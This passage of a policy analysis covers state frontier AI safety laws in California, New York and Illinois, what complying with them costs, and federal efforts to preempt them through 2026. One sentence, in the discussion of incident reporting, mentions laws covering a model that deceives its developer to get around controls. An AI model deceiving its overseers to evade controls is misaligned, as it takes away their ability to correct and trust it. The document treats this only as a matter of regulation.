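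Matching laws also leave less room for a deal. Suppose state laws cost a company 100, of which 70 pays for safety work and 30 pays for meeting the same duties in several slightly different ways. If q is 0.1, the company would accept a federal law costing up to 90. A single federal law avoids the duplication, so all 90 could go to safety work.

Supporters of safety rules face a similar choice. Suppose, crudely, that they value a law by how much companies spend on safety work because of it. If they refuse a deal, they have a 90% chance of keeping state laws that lead to 70 in safety spending, which is worth 63 on average. They should therefore accept any federal law that leads to more than 63. A federal law that costs companies between 63 and 90 would leave both sides better off.

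Now suppose the states make their laws identical, and the 30 spent on duplication disappears. S falls to 70, so the company will accept a federal law costing at most 63. Safety supporters still want at least 63, so neither side can gain from a deal. In this example, a deal was worthwhile only because differing state laws wasted money.

A federal law could bring other benefits that would make a deal possible again. Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the federal government should lead the testing of advanced models because no state could fully match its expertise, resources and access. If federal testers could find dangers that state regulators would miss, the same spending might improve safety more. Supporters might then accept a federal law that cost companies less than the state laws did.

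Under Lehane's "reverse federalism," matching state laws might substitute for federal legislation. He told Bordelon that OpenAI wanted large states to "mirror each other" and create a national standard in practice. The plan followed the example of data privacy, where technology lobbyists had secured near-identical laws in many states while Congress never passed a federal one.

In July 2026, Lehane still called a federal framework essential and argued that building on the matching state laws should make it easier to establish. This seems plausible, because matching laws give Congress a text that several states and companies have already accepted.

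### What the model leaves out

Some companies may want regulation even if no state has passed a law. According to Bordelon, Lehane said OpenAI was asking states for relatively strong safety rules that could help halt or reverse growing public opposition to AI. If federal rules cost a company 20 but improved its public standing, which it valued at 15, the net cost would be 5. The company might then accept the rules in exchange for relief from very mild state laws. An outsider who saw only the acceptance could easily overestimate the state laws' influence.

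Companies also differ in how much pressure from state laws it would take for them to accept federal rules. A federal audit requirement costs less for a developer that already hires outside auditors than for one that has never done so. Differing state rules may burden a small company much more than a rival with a large legal department. Congress does not need every company to agree, but a few wealthy opponents may be able to stop a bill that most of the others would accept.

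A company can also try to weaken state laws instead of escaping them. Lehane told Bordelon that OpenAI's lobbyists had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the states' governors. If such lobbying costs less than federal safety rules would, a company can reduce S directly and needs a deal in Congress less.

Finally, legislators who can block a bill have their own aims. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the amendment that removed the 2025 moratorium. IAPP's *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption* describes the package her office was negotiating in 2026. It included the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which concerns AI imitations of people's voices and likenesses. Companies might well accept such a package in return for preemption, but it would do little about catastrophic risks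 from frontier models. Leicht argues more generally that popular concerns such as child safety and jobs do not lead to frontier safety rules, and that frontier safety advocates need their own leverage.

### Conditions the theory needs

For state laws to bring about federal safety rules in the way the forcing claim describes, several things would have to be true:

- Companies expect present and future state laws to cost them more than the federal rules would.
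- They have no cheaper way to avoid that cost, such as weakening state bills or persuading states to copy one another.
- They see little chance of bare preemption, whether through Congress, federal agencies or the courts.
- The federal law overrides enough state law, for long enough, to be worth a concession.
- Legislators who can block the bill want frontier safety rules in particular and will not settle for something else.
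- Those legislators, and the groups they listen to, are willing to give up the state laws if the federal rules are strong enough.
- The resulting bill can get through Congress and past the president.

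## What the state laws demand and what compliance costs

State laws can force a federal standard only if they are costly enough that frontier developers would accept federal safety duties to escape them. The laws in California, New York and Illinois probably don't cost large developers much so far. They mainly require publishing and reporting, much of which the leading companies already did voluntarily. SB 1047 would have been a far heavier burden, but it never became law. Most of the pressure on companies must therefore come from laws and rules that states have yet to write.

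### SB 1047, the strict bill that failed

The California Legislature's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, and to expensive fine-tuned versions of them. Before training began, a developer's duties would have included protecting the model against theft, building in a way to shut down every copy it controlled, and writing a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it.

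Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model.

The bill required a yearly independent audit and gave companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. A chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement to the attorney general assessing the harm the model might do. When a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the cloud provider had to check who the customer was and whether it intended to train one.

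For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum fines would be $100 million and $300 million. The attorney general could also ask for damages and a court order. A court deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care would consider how its safety protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models, so falling behind rivals on safety would have added to a company's legal risk.

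No other government was considering anything this strict. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest models rather than to its cost, though he did worry about curtailing innovation. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules to take account of how people used a system, for instance whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. But he rejected the idea that California should not regulate AI, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. The veto therefore gave developers little reason to think California would stop trying to regulate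 them.

### What the enacted laws require

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, who recommended narrower measures in a June 2025 report. Wiener revised SB 53 to fit their recommendations (Tran 2025, *Governing Frontier AI*). The final law left out most of what would have made SB 1047 expensive. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the dropped provisions include the shutdown requirement, the duties before training, the yearly audits, the 72-hour deadline and the fines tied to computing costs. CSIS reports that legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before passage.

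*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer's safety framework to cover ten subjects. They include the point at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards the company then applies, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using a model inside the company. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new model. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments in that report and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

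SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a framework, but it makes companies' formerly voluntary promises enforceable by requiring them to follow whatever framework they publish. The state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois adopted most of this. California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois took its 72-hour reporting deadline from New York rather than California, as Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) shows. Its fines also match New York's, based on the figures in JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

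| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one, follow it and review it yearly | Same | Large developers must publish one |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if imminent |
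| Independent audit | Not required, but large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved | Same as California | Every year from 2028, with published results |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Power to write rules | Only to recognise equivalent federal reporting standards | Broad, held by an office in the Department of Financial Services | No explicit power |
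| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with the new office policing registration | Attorney general |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties later |

The gap between 15 days and 72 hours may matter less than it appears, because few events count as critical safety incidents. In California and New York, a company must report the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke deception, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

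Estimates of how many companies the laws cover range from two to eight. As of May 2026, CSIS found only three models in a public database that were above the computing threshold, which would make xAI and OpenAI the only large developers covered. Brookings' estimate of five to eight companies is more plausible, because developers often keep their computing figures private and later fine-tuning also counts towards the threshold.

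### How New York's law changed after it passed

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much closer to SB 1047. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk and required "appropriate safeguards" against such a risk. Developers had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Fines ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could seek a court order to stop a violation. An early draft also required outside evaluation, but the legislature dropped that requirement before the vote.

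New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it later, and Governor Hochul did this with the state's frontier AI bill in December 2025. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

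The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed the original and replaced it with a version based on California's law. It dropped the deployment ban and the requirements for safeguards and test records, and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The original would have required developers to report a theft of model weights that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Under the new text, they must report such a theft only if someone has been injured or killed.

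The rewrite also added duties for large developers, who must register with a new state office, disclose their main owners, pay a share of the office's running costs and send it regular summaries of risks from internal use. The office can write rules to implement the act and may consider requiring further reports and publications. California's emergency services office has no comparable power.

Removing the deployment ban probably mattered far more to companies than cutting the fines. A dispute over whether a model posed an unreasonable risk could have delayed a product worth billions of dollars. Under the amended act, a company can release a risky model as long as it reports honestly and follows its own framework.

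### What Illinois added

Illinois's act requires the independent audits that California and New York had dropped, which Levi and colleagues considered a significant step beyond the other two laws. The audits do not start until 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the duty to publish a safety framework also starts in the act's second phase, so the act will add relatively little during 2027 for companies already complying with California's law.

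An audit mainly changes enforcement after a company publishes its framework. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, enforcement in California depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. In Illinois, an auditor will look for violations every year, even if nobody has complained.

### What compliance costs

Any estimate of what these laws cost has to leave out work that companies would have done without them. Suppose a developer spends $20 million a year on safety testing and reporting, and would have spent $19 million if no state had passed a law. The laws cost it $1 million a year, and an estimate that counted the full $20 million would be 20 times the true cost. Even the company has to guess what it would otherwise have spent, so a reliable total is hard to produce.

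Paperwork is probably a small part of the cost. Developers commonly publish a "system card" with a new model, describing its abilities and the tests they ran on it. In California and New York, a system card that contains the required information counts as a transparency report. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the same arrangement in Illinois. Companies that sell models in Europe have to do similar work there. CSIS found that European Union rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any of the state laws.

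Davis Wright Tremaine says that New York's law will require companies to assess risks, keep unredacted records for five years and watch for unauthorised access to model weights. They will also need a process for telling an ordinary software bug from a critical safety incident quickly enough to meet the 72-hour deadline. The firm suggests negotiating with the state to submit risk summaries less often than every three months. These tasks require lawyers and engineers, but a company that trains frontier models needs most of the same systems to protect its own property.

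The fines are small relative to a large developer's revenue. A large developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that and a $3 million fine less than 0.6%. Fines for several violations could add up because, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws do not clearly cap what a company can owe for a single day. A public finding that a company had misled people about catastrophic risk might hurt it more than the fine.

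New York's charge for running its new office is harder to predict. If the office hypothetically cost $10 million a year and five companies split the bill evenly, each would pay $2 million. The real charge would have to be many times larger than that to affect a major developer's strategy.

The audits could become the largest new expense. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* tells developers to plan for them when building their compliance programmes. The cost will depend on how much the auditor has to check. An audit could take months if a company's framework makes dozens of specific commitments, but might take only a few days if the framework commits the company to very little.

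### How far the laws follow existing practice

In both the California and New York statutes, legislators found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. They said they acted because some developers' disclosures were inconsistent or insufficient. Tran makes the same distinction, writing that SB 53 formalised what Anthropic and a few others were doing and put pressure on companies such as xAI, which had drawn criticism for saying little about its safety testing.

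CSIS reached a similar conclusion by comparing nine frameworks: six state bills, the EU's code of practice, a set of international commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. Under all nine, a developer should write a safety protocol, publish it, assess its models' risks and take steps to reduce them. After California enacted the milder SB 53, bills in New York and Massachusetts became more like it. CSIS also noted that the same few companies had advised legislators on nearly all of these frameworks, which helps explain why the results resemble what the companies already did.

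SB 53 appears to have required little even of xAI, which had lagged behind. According to Bullock, xAI complies by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its safety practices in cursory and general terms. Bullock sees no realistic way for California to make xAI publish as much as its competitors do.

Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a developer can discard a safety commitment by publishing an updated policy. SB 53 requires the company to publish its reasons within 30 days, but the state cannot reject them. The law also does not require a developer to act on a catastrophic risk it has found in a model already on the market. The group quotes Newsom, who signed the law, as conceding that it "does a little, not enough."

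Making promises enforceable may even discourage companies from making specific ones. A developer that promises to run a particular test before every release can be fined for skipping it, but it is much harder to prove that a developer broke a promise to "consider appropriate testing." Public criticism and customers' expectations still encourage companies to be specific, and most of xAI's competitors have kept publishing more detail than the law requires.

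The existing practice that the laws follow is not necessarily good. CSIS cites ratings by SaferAI, a risk-management group, in which the best company scored 34% for the maturity of its risk management. It also cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. A law that required much better practice could therefore cost companies far more than the current laws do.

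### Whether states can enforce the laws

Only California's law was in force during 2026, so any penalty under these three laws before 2027 must have come from California's attorney general. Outsiders have had little way to see how California's law is working because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The state's first summary of those reports, with companies' names removed, is not due until 1 January 2027, and New York's equivalent is due a year later.

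Illinois has a harder task because it has to make an audit system work. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and to have "demonstrated competence", but Bullock notes that the law gives no agency explicit power to define either term. AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete for customers by being lenient, until little restrains them except the chance of a lawsuit after something goes wrong. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that Illinois will not license auditors.

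SB 1047 was meant to deal with this problem. A California agency would have written rules for audits, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models that included experts on AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons. Illinois brought back the audit requirement but did not create a similar regulator. Bullock calls the Illinois act's audit provisions well designed and does not blame its drafters. He thinks the state lacks the staff and expertise to run a technical programme for companies based elsewhere.

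The risk of lax auditing may be somewhat smaller than Bullock suggests. According to CSIS, auditors can face penalties under SB 315 if they fail in their duties, which gives them a reason to be careful. But CSIS worries that the penalties will deter the independent researchers who now do much of this work. If so, developers will have fewer auditors to choose from, and the remaining auditors may depend more on a few clients.

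New York is better placed. Its Department of Financial Services has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks it may seek a similar leading role in AI. The department can write rules, and the companies pay for its work. But Bullock doubts, partly for constitutional reasons, that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as rigorously as a federal department could.

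Weak enforcement makes state laws cheaper for companies, which gives them less reason to accept federal duties in exchange for relief from those laws. The savings may go to careless companies that do the minimum, since a careful company will pay for compliance whether or not the state checks.

### Why companies might still fear state law

A company planning several years ahead has to allow for changes in the requirements. New York's new office can add reporting requirements without another vote by the legislature. It probably could not restore the deployment ban, but it could require much more detail than California does, and developers would have to provide it regardless of what other states required. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. According to SB 53's findings, the state may also need further legislation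 if smaller developers' models become dangerous.

Other states have bills pending. The Massachusetts bill closely follows SB 53, but Michigan's would require audits and apply to much cheaper models. CSIS reports that it would cover models that cost as little as $5 million in computing, if the developer had spent $100 million on models over the previous year. CSIS thinks Michigan may drop the audits as its bill advances, as California did. Illinois's audit requirement makes that harder to assume and makes audits easier for other states to adopt, because a company that already pays for a yearly audit has less reason to fight a similar requirement in a second state.

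Overlap between the laws is a smaller worry, since a company that meets the strictest version of each duty should satisfy all three states. It will still have to register separately in New York and Illinois. California and New York let companies follow an equivalent federal standard instead, but only for incident reports, not frameworks. Cities and counties are unlikely to add many requirements, because California's SB 53 blocks new local rules on frontier developers' handling of catastrophic risk and Illinois goes further by reserving AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

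The return of a deployment ban would be much more serious for companies. CSIS expects the case for one to grow stronger as models become more dangerous. Suppose a company sees a 5% chance that a large state will pass a ban that delays one of its models and costs it $1 billion. Its expected loss would be $50 million, or 50 times the largest fine for a first violation under any of the three laws. The chance may be lower than 5%, though, because the governors of California and New York have both already blocked such a ban.

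## Attempts to override state laws without federal safety rules

A company that fears stricter state laws has no need to accept federal safety rules if the federal government will override the state laws without them. Between May 2025 and March 2026, Republicans in Congress and the White House tried four times to give companies that relief, through a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order and a request for new legislation. By December 2026, none of these attempts had overridden a frontier safety law.

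### The 2025 moratorium

On 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill by a single vote. One provision would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models or systems. No state had enacted a frontier safety law, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act were before the California and New York legislatures. The moratorium would have made both unenforceable until 2035 without placing any safety duties on developers.

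To fit the Senate's budget rules, Ted Cruz turned the ban into a condition on broadband funding. A state that wanted a share of $500 million in new money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. This was a weaker threat than the House version, since California could probably have afforded to turn the money down. But critics said the drafting might also put states' existing broadband grants at risk.

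Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium, as 40 attorneys general from both parties had already done. Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year moratorium that exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's likenesses, provided those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child-safety groups and other critics thought this condition would undo the exemptions. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment removing the moratorium.

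More senators supported the moratorium than voted for it. Cruz voted to remove the provision, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Once Blackburn had withdrawn, the moratorium's supporters had little to gain by voting for a provision that was going to lose. Two days earlier, they had been close enough to the simple majority required under the budget rules to bargain over exemptions. Those exemptions would not have covered SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so a slightly different bargain might have blocked both before either became law.

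### The defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so it attracts measures that might not pass alone. In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to it. That month, President Trump also called for preemption, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

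California had enacted SB 53 by then, so this attempt could have overridden an existing frontier law. Its backers never settled on a public text, so it is hard to say what they would have offered in exchange for overriding state laws. Whitford (2025), in *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*, reported early warnings from state politicians in both parties. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, said that preemption without a federal regulatory standard would be "legislative malpractice". This statement does not establish whether he would have accepted preemption with such a standard.

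Sanders opposed the plan, as did Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. It was also harder to pass than in July, because the defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate and therefore some Democratic support. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defence bill was not the best place for preemption and that its supporters would look for another. The bill's importance may have hurt their chances, because members who wanted to pass it on time had good reason to keep a fight about AI out of it.

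### The December 2025 executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December, just over a week after Scalise's announcement. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order told federal agencies to challenge states and threaten their funding until Congress set a national standard. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says the standard should protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities, but it doesn't mention catastrophic risk.

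The order names only one state law, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, but two of the order's instructions could also affect the frontier laws SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mostly require disclosure and reporting. The Commerce Department had to identify state laws that may compel developers to "disclose or report information" in a way that violates the Constitution. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then had to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.

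According to Jung, the Justice Department was the only agency to meet its deadline.

| What the order asked for | Deadline | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| A Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
| A Commerce Department list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Still unpublished on 22 June |
| A notice denying some broadband money to the states on that list | 11 March 2026 | Postponed in March, and still unpublished on 22 June |
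| A Federal Trade Commission statement on state laws that make models alter truthful outputs | 11 March 2026 | A proposed version, issued for comment on 1 July |
| An FCC proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list on 22 June |
| A proposal for legislation | None | Published on 20 March |

The missing Commerce list matters most for frontier developers. The FCC's deadline runs from the list's publication, so the delay also held up its proceeding, the step aimed most directly at disclosure laws. The proceeding might have achieved little anyway if the FCC lacks the authority to override state law, as Phillips-Robins and Singer think.

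The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) got further, but on a subject that has little to do with frontier safety. In a proposed statement, it warns companies that they may be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state law, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The commission reasons that federal law overrides a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the commission that it has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Even if the commission is right, its theory would not apply to SB 53, which does not require companies to change their models' outputs.

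### The federal lawsuits

The attorney general's memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) creates a Justice Department task force and gives it three grounds for suing. The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful". The Institute for Law & AI reads the third ground as permission to use any legal argument the department can come up with.

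Its first case began when xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over the discrimination law. The federal government moved to join the suit two weeks later. In its announcement, the Justice Department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The department said the law made companies prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races and sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, making a similar complaint about diversity rules.

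The day the department intervened, Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement. Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement for the law on 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued. Jung counts this as a win for the task force and says the court fully blocked enforcement, while Broadband Breakfast says Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled on the suits. Both accounts can be true if the court's order only put the agreed pause into effect. In that case, the government never had to prove its constitutional argument.

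In August, the department filed a statement supporting xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, as reported in Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Neither this case nor the Colorado one concerned a frontier safety law.

The argument used in Colorado would do little against SB 53, which does not regulate discrimination. An argument from interstate commerce fits better because SB 53 affects how companies behave nationwide. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the sale of pork, even though most of the farms it affected were in other states. A free-speech challenge might be a greater threat to SB 53. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report on how they moderated certain kinds of content. California could answer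 that a safety framework describes a company's own testing and security, which is less controversial than its opinions on hate speech. The possibility that a free-speech challenge would succeed is a serious reason for a company to hold out, but the company can hardly count on it.

Jung adds that a lawsuit can attack only one law at a time, that proving a law unconstitutional is slow, and that the department will find it harder to bring cases without a company such as xAI as the plaintiff. In November 2026 the department also took on a different kind of AI work, creating a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

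### The broadband money

The order told the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible, as far as federal law allowed, for leftover money from a federal programme called Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD). About $21 billion remained after states had planned their broadband construction, and they hoped to spend it on other things.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs the programme, postponed its decision days before the March deadline. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding, State AI* (2026) reports that the agency said it needed time to review comments and hear from state broadband offices. In September the agency decided to spend some of the money on homes and businesses that still had no service, and said guidance on other uses would follow once it had a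 better idea of the cost. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) gives a timetable under which this extra round could take 277 days, so states might not get an answer until mid-2027.

The extra round also weakens the threat by reducing the money left to withhold. One estimate put the round's cost at between $5.6 billion and $9.3 billion, which would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion. That is still enough that a state legislator might reasonably hesitate to risk a share of it. But states with no AI laws were waiting for their money too. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that two Republicans, Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, were among six senators who pressed the administration for the overdue guidance.

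The order also asked agencies to consider attaching conditions to other grants. A state with a conflicting AI law could keep a grant by agreeing not to enforce the law while it received the money. Such an agreement would have suspended the law in practice without a vote in Congress. Six months after the order, the Associated Press found no indication that the White House had withheld money from any state (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging*, ABC News, 2026).

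### How states responded

Two of the three frontier laws came after the order, and New York's came only eight days later. The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes. When asked about Trump's threat, its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that "we're pretty independent".

Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans sponsored some of them. According to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), in December the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, still described interest from both parties.

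The order could still have made state laws milder than they would otherwise have been. The Associated Press found legislators writing narrower bills than before, but it linked the change to governors who had vetoed or derailed earlier ones. California had also finished weakening SB 53 before Trump signed the order.

### The March 2026 framework

On 20 March 2026, the White House published its recommendations for AI legislation. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* notes that earlier White House documents on AI set out broad strategy, while this one explicitly asked Congress to pass laws. By asking, the administration partly conceded that federal agencies could not override state laws on their own. Jung reads the request as a shift in the administration's strategy.

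The framework was the clearest threat yet to the frontier laws. It said states should not regulate AI development, calling it "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affected foreign policy and national security. Laws governing how developers assess and reduce the risks of new models would be obvious targets. States would keep their general laws against fraud and their protections for children and consumers, and would still decide where data centres go and how their own agencies use AI.

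Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that, in return for preempting state laws, the White House proposed age checks and other protections for children, help for people facing higher electricity bills because of data centres, and stronger enforcement against AI scams. The administration opposed a new AI regulator and preferred to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. These proposals may have had merit, but none would replace a safety framework or an incident report, so the plan still amounted to preemption without federal frontier safety rules.

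House Democrats answered the same day with the GUARDRAILS Act, a bill to preserve states' power to regulate AI. One of its sponsors, Don Beyer, accused the White House of trying to kill state laws "without setting even minimally acceptable federal guardrails".

The framework was not a bill, so it never came to a vote. The legislators who took up the request added more duties for developers than the White House had asked for. Blackburn's draft, also released that day, included a duty of care and a federal programme to evaluate advanced models, and the House draft of June 2026 combined its override of state laws with federal safety duties. This is some evidence for the forcing claim's fourth step, in which legislators refuse to override state laws without safety provisions, but it doesn't show that companies were willing to accept those provisions.

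### How much of the resistance concerned frontier risk

Frontier safety seems to have been a minor reason for the 2025 defeats. Blackburn bargained over protections for children and musicians. Republican governors objected to losing their own powers and would have done so whatever the subject. The broad alliance that Transformer described included AI safety advocates, but they could not have produced the 99–1 vote on their own.

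The White House's order said that any proposed legislation should exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI. The March framework kept these exemptions and added fraud and consumer protection. Neither document exempted frontier safety laws. The White House apparently wanted to placate the opponents who had defeated the moratorium and did not think it needed to placate the supporters of SB 53.

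For a company, this suggests that a narrow override might succeed where a broad one failed. If Congress overrode only the rules on frontier models and left every child-safety and consumer law in place, much of the alliance would have less reason to oppose the bill. Congress has never voted on such a bill, so the 99–1 result is weak evidence of its chances.

By the middle of 2026, though, frontier laws had gained defenders. The near-unanimous vote in Illinois was for a frontier safety law, although state legislators who support such a law might not mind if Congress replaced it. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties called on Congress to create a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). They were concerned with how companies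 develop AI, which the White House wanted to stop states from regulating.

The June House draft partly tested the narrower approach, since its three-year override left alone state laws on how people use AI. Valerie Foushee, a Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, still denounced "any and all efforts" to preempt the states. Because the draft also included federal duties, an override without any would probably have done worse among Democrats.

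### What companies could expect from holding out

All four attempts took place while Republicans held the presidency, the House and the Senate. Supporters of preemption without federal safety rules are unlikely to get better conditions soon. With Democrats controlling both chambers from January 2027, a bill that only cancelled state frontier laws would need Democratic leaders' help to reach a vote. Broadband Breakfast reports that the leading House bill was already being rewritten in November to protect stronger state rules.

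In June 2025, a company could reasonably have thought there was a nearly even chance that state AI laws would be overridden without federal safety rules. As of December 2026, the chance of this happening in the next two years is probably below one in ten. Both figures are guesses, but the chance has fairly clearly fallen. Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom who wants Congress to settle the question, had concluded by June that "States remain in the driver's seat."

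Colorado gives companies the main reason to be more hopeful. The state paused its law within about two weeks of being sued and replaced it within five, without the involvement of Congress or an appeals court. But Governor Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, and the legislature had already delayed it once. California is unlikely to abandon SB 53 so easily, since Governor Newsom negotiated it himself and some of the companies it covers supported it.

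Even a company that gives up on preempting state laws without federal safety rules may see no need for a deal while those laws still cost little to follow, since it could comply and wait.

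## How AI companies responded

OpenAI and Anthropic both sought federal legislation rather than only complying with state laws and waiting. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed state regulation of frontier models, but by the summer of 2026 it was endorsing state laws and asking Congress for binding safety duties. Anthropic had cautiously supported state regulation since 2024 and later asked for far more than any state required. But the bill its staff then took to Congress was much weaker than its public proposals.

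### OpenAI's preference for federal rules

OpenAI (2024) opposed California's SB 1047 in a letter to Scott Wiener on 21 August 2024. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and America's ability to compete. Federal agencies already had experts on biological and nuclear weapons, and Kwon thought California would compete with them for scarce staff. He also predicted that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state.

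Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since Kwon objected to having California's attorney general and a new state board enforce the bill's safety protocols, but not to what the protocols would contain.

The federal measures Kwon praised were mostly voluntary. They included AI companies' promises to the White House and a bill to give congressional backing to the government's AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. The next day, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Governor Newsom that SB 1047 would duplicate federal efforts, though there was little binding federal regulation at the time.

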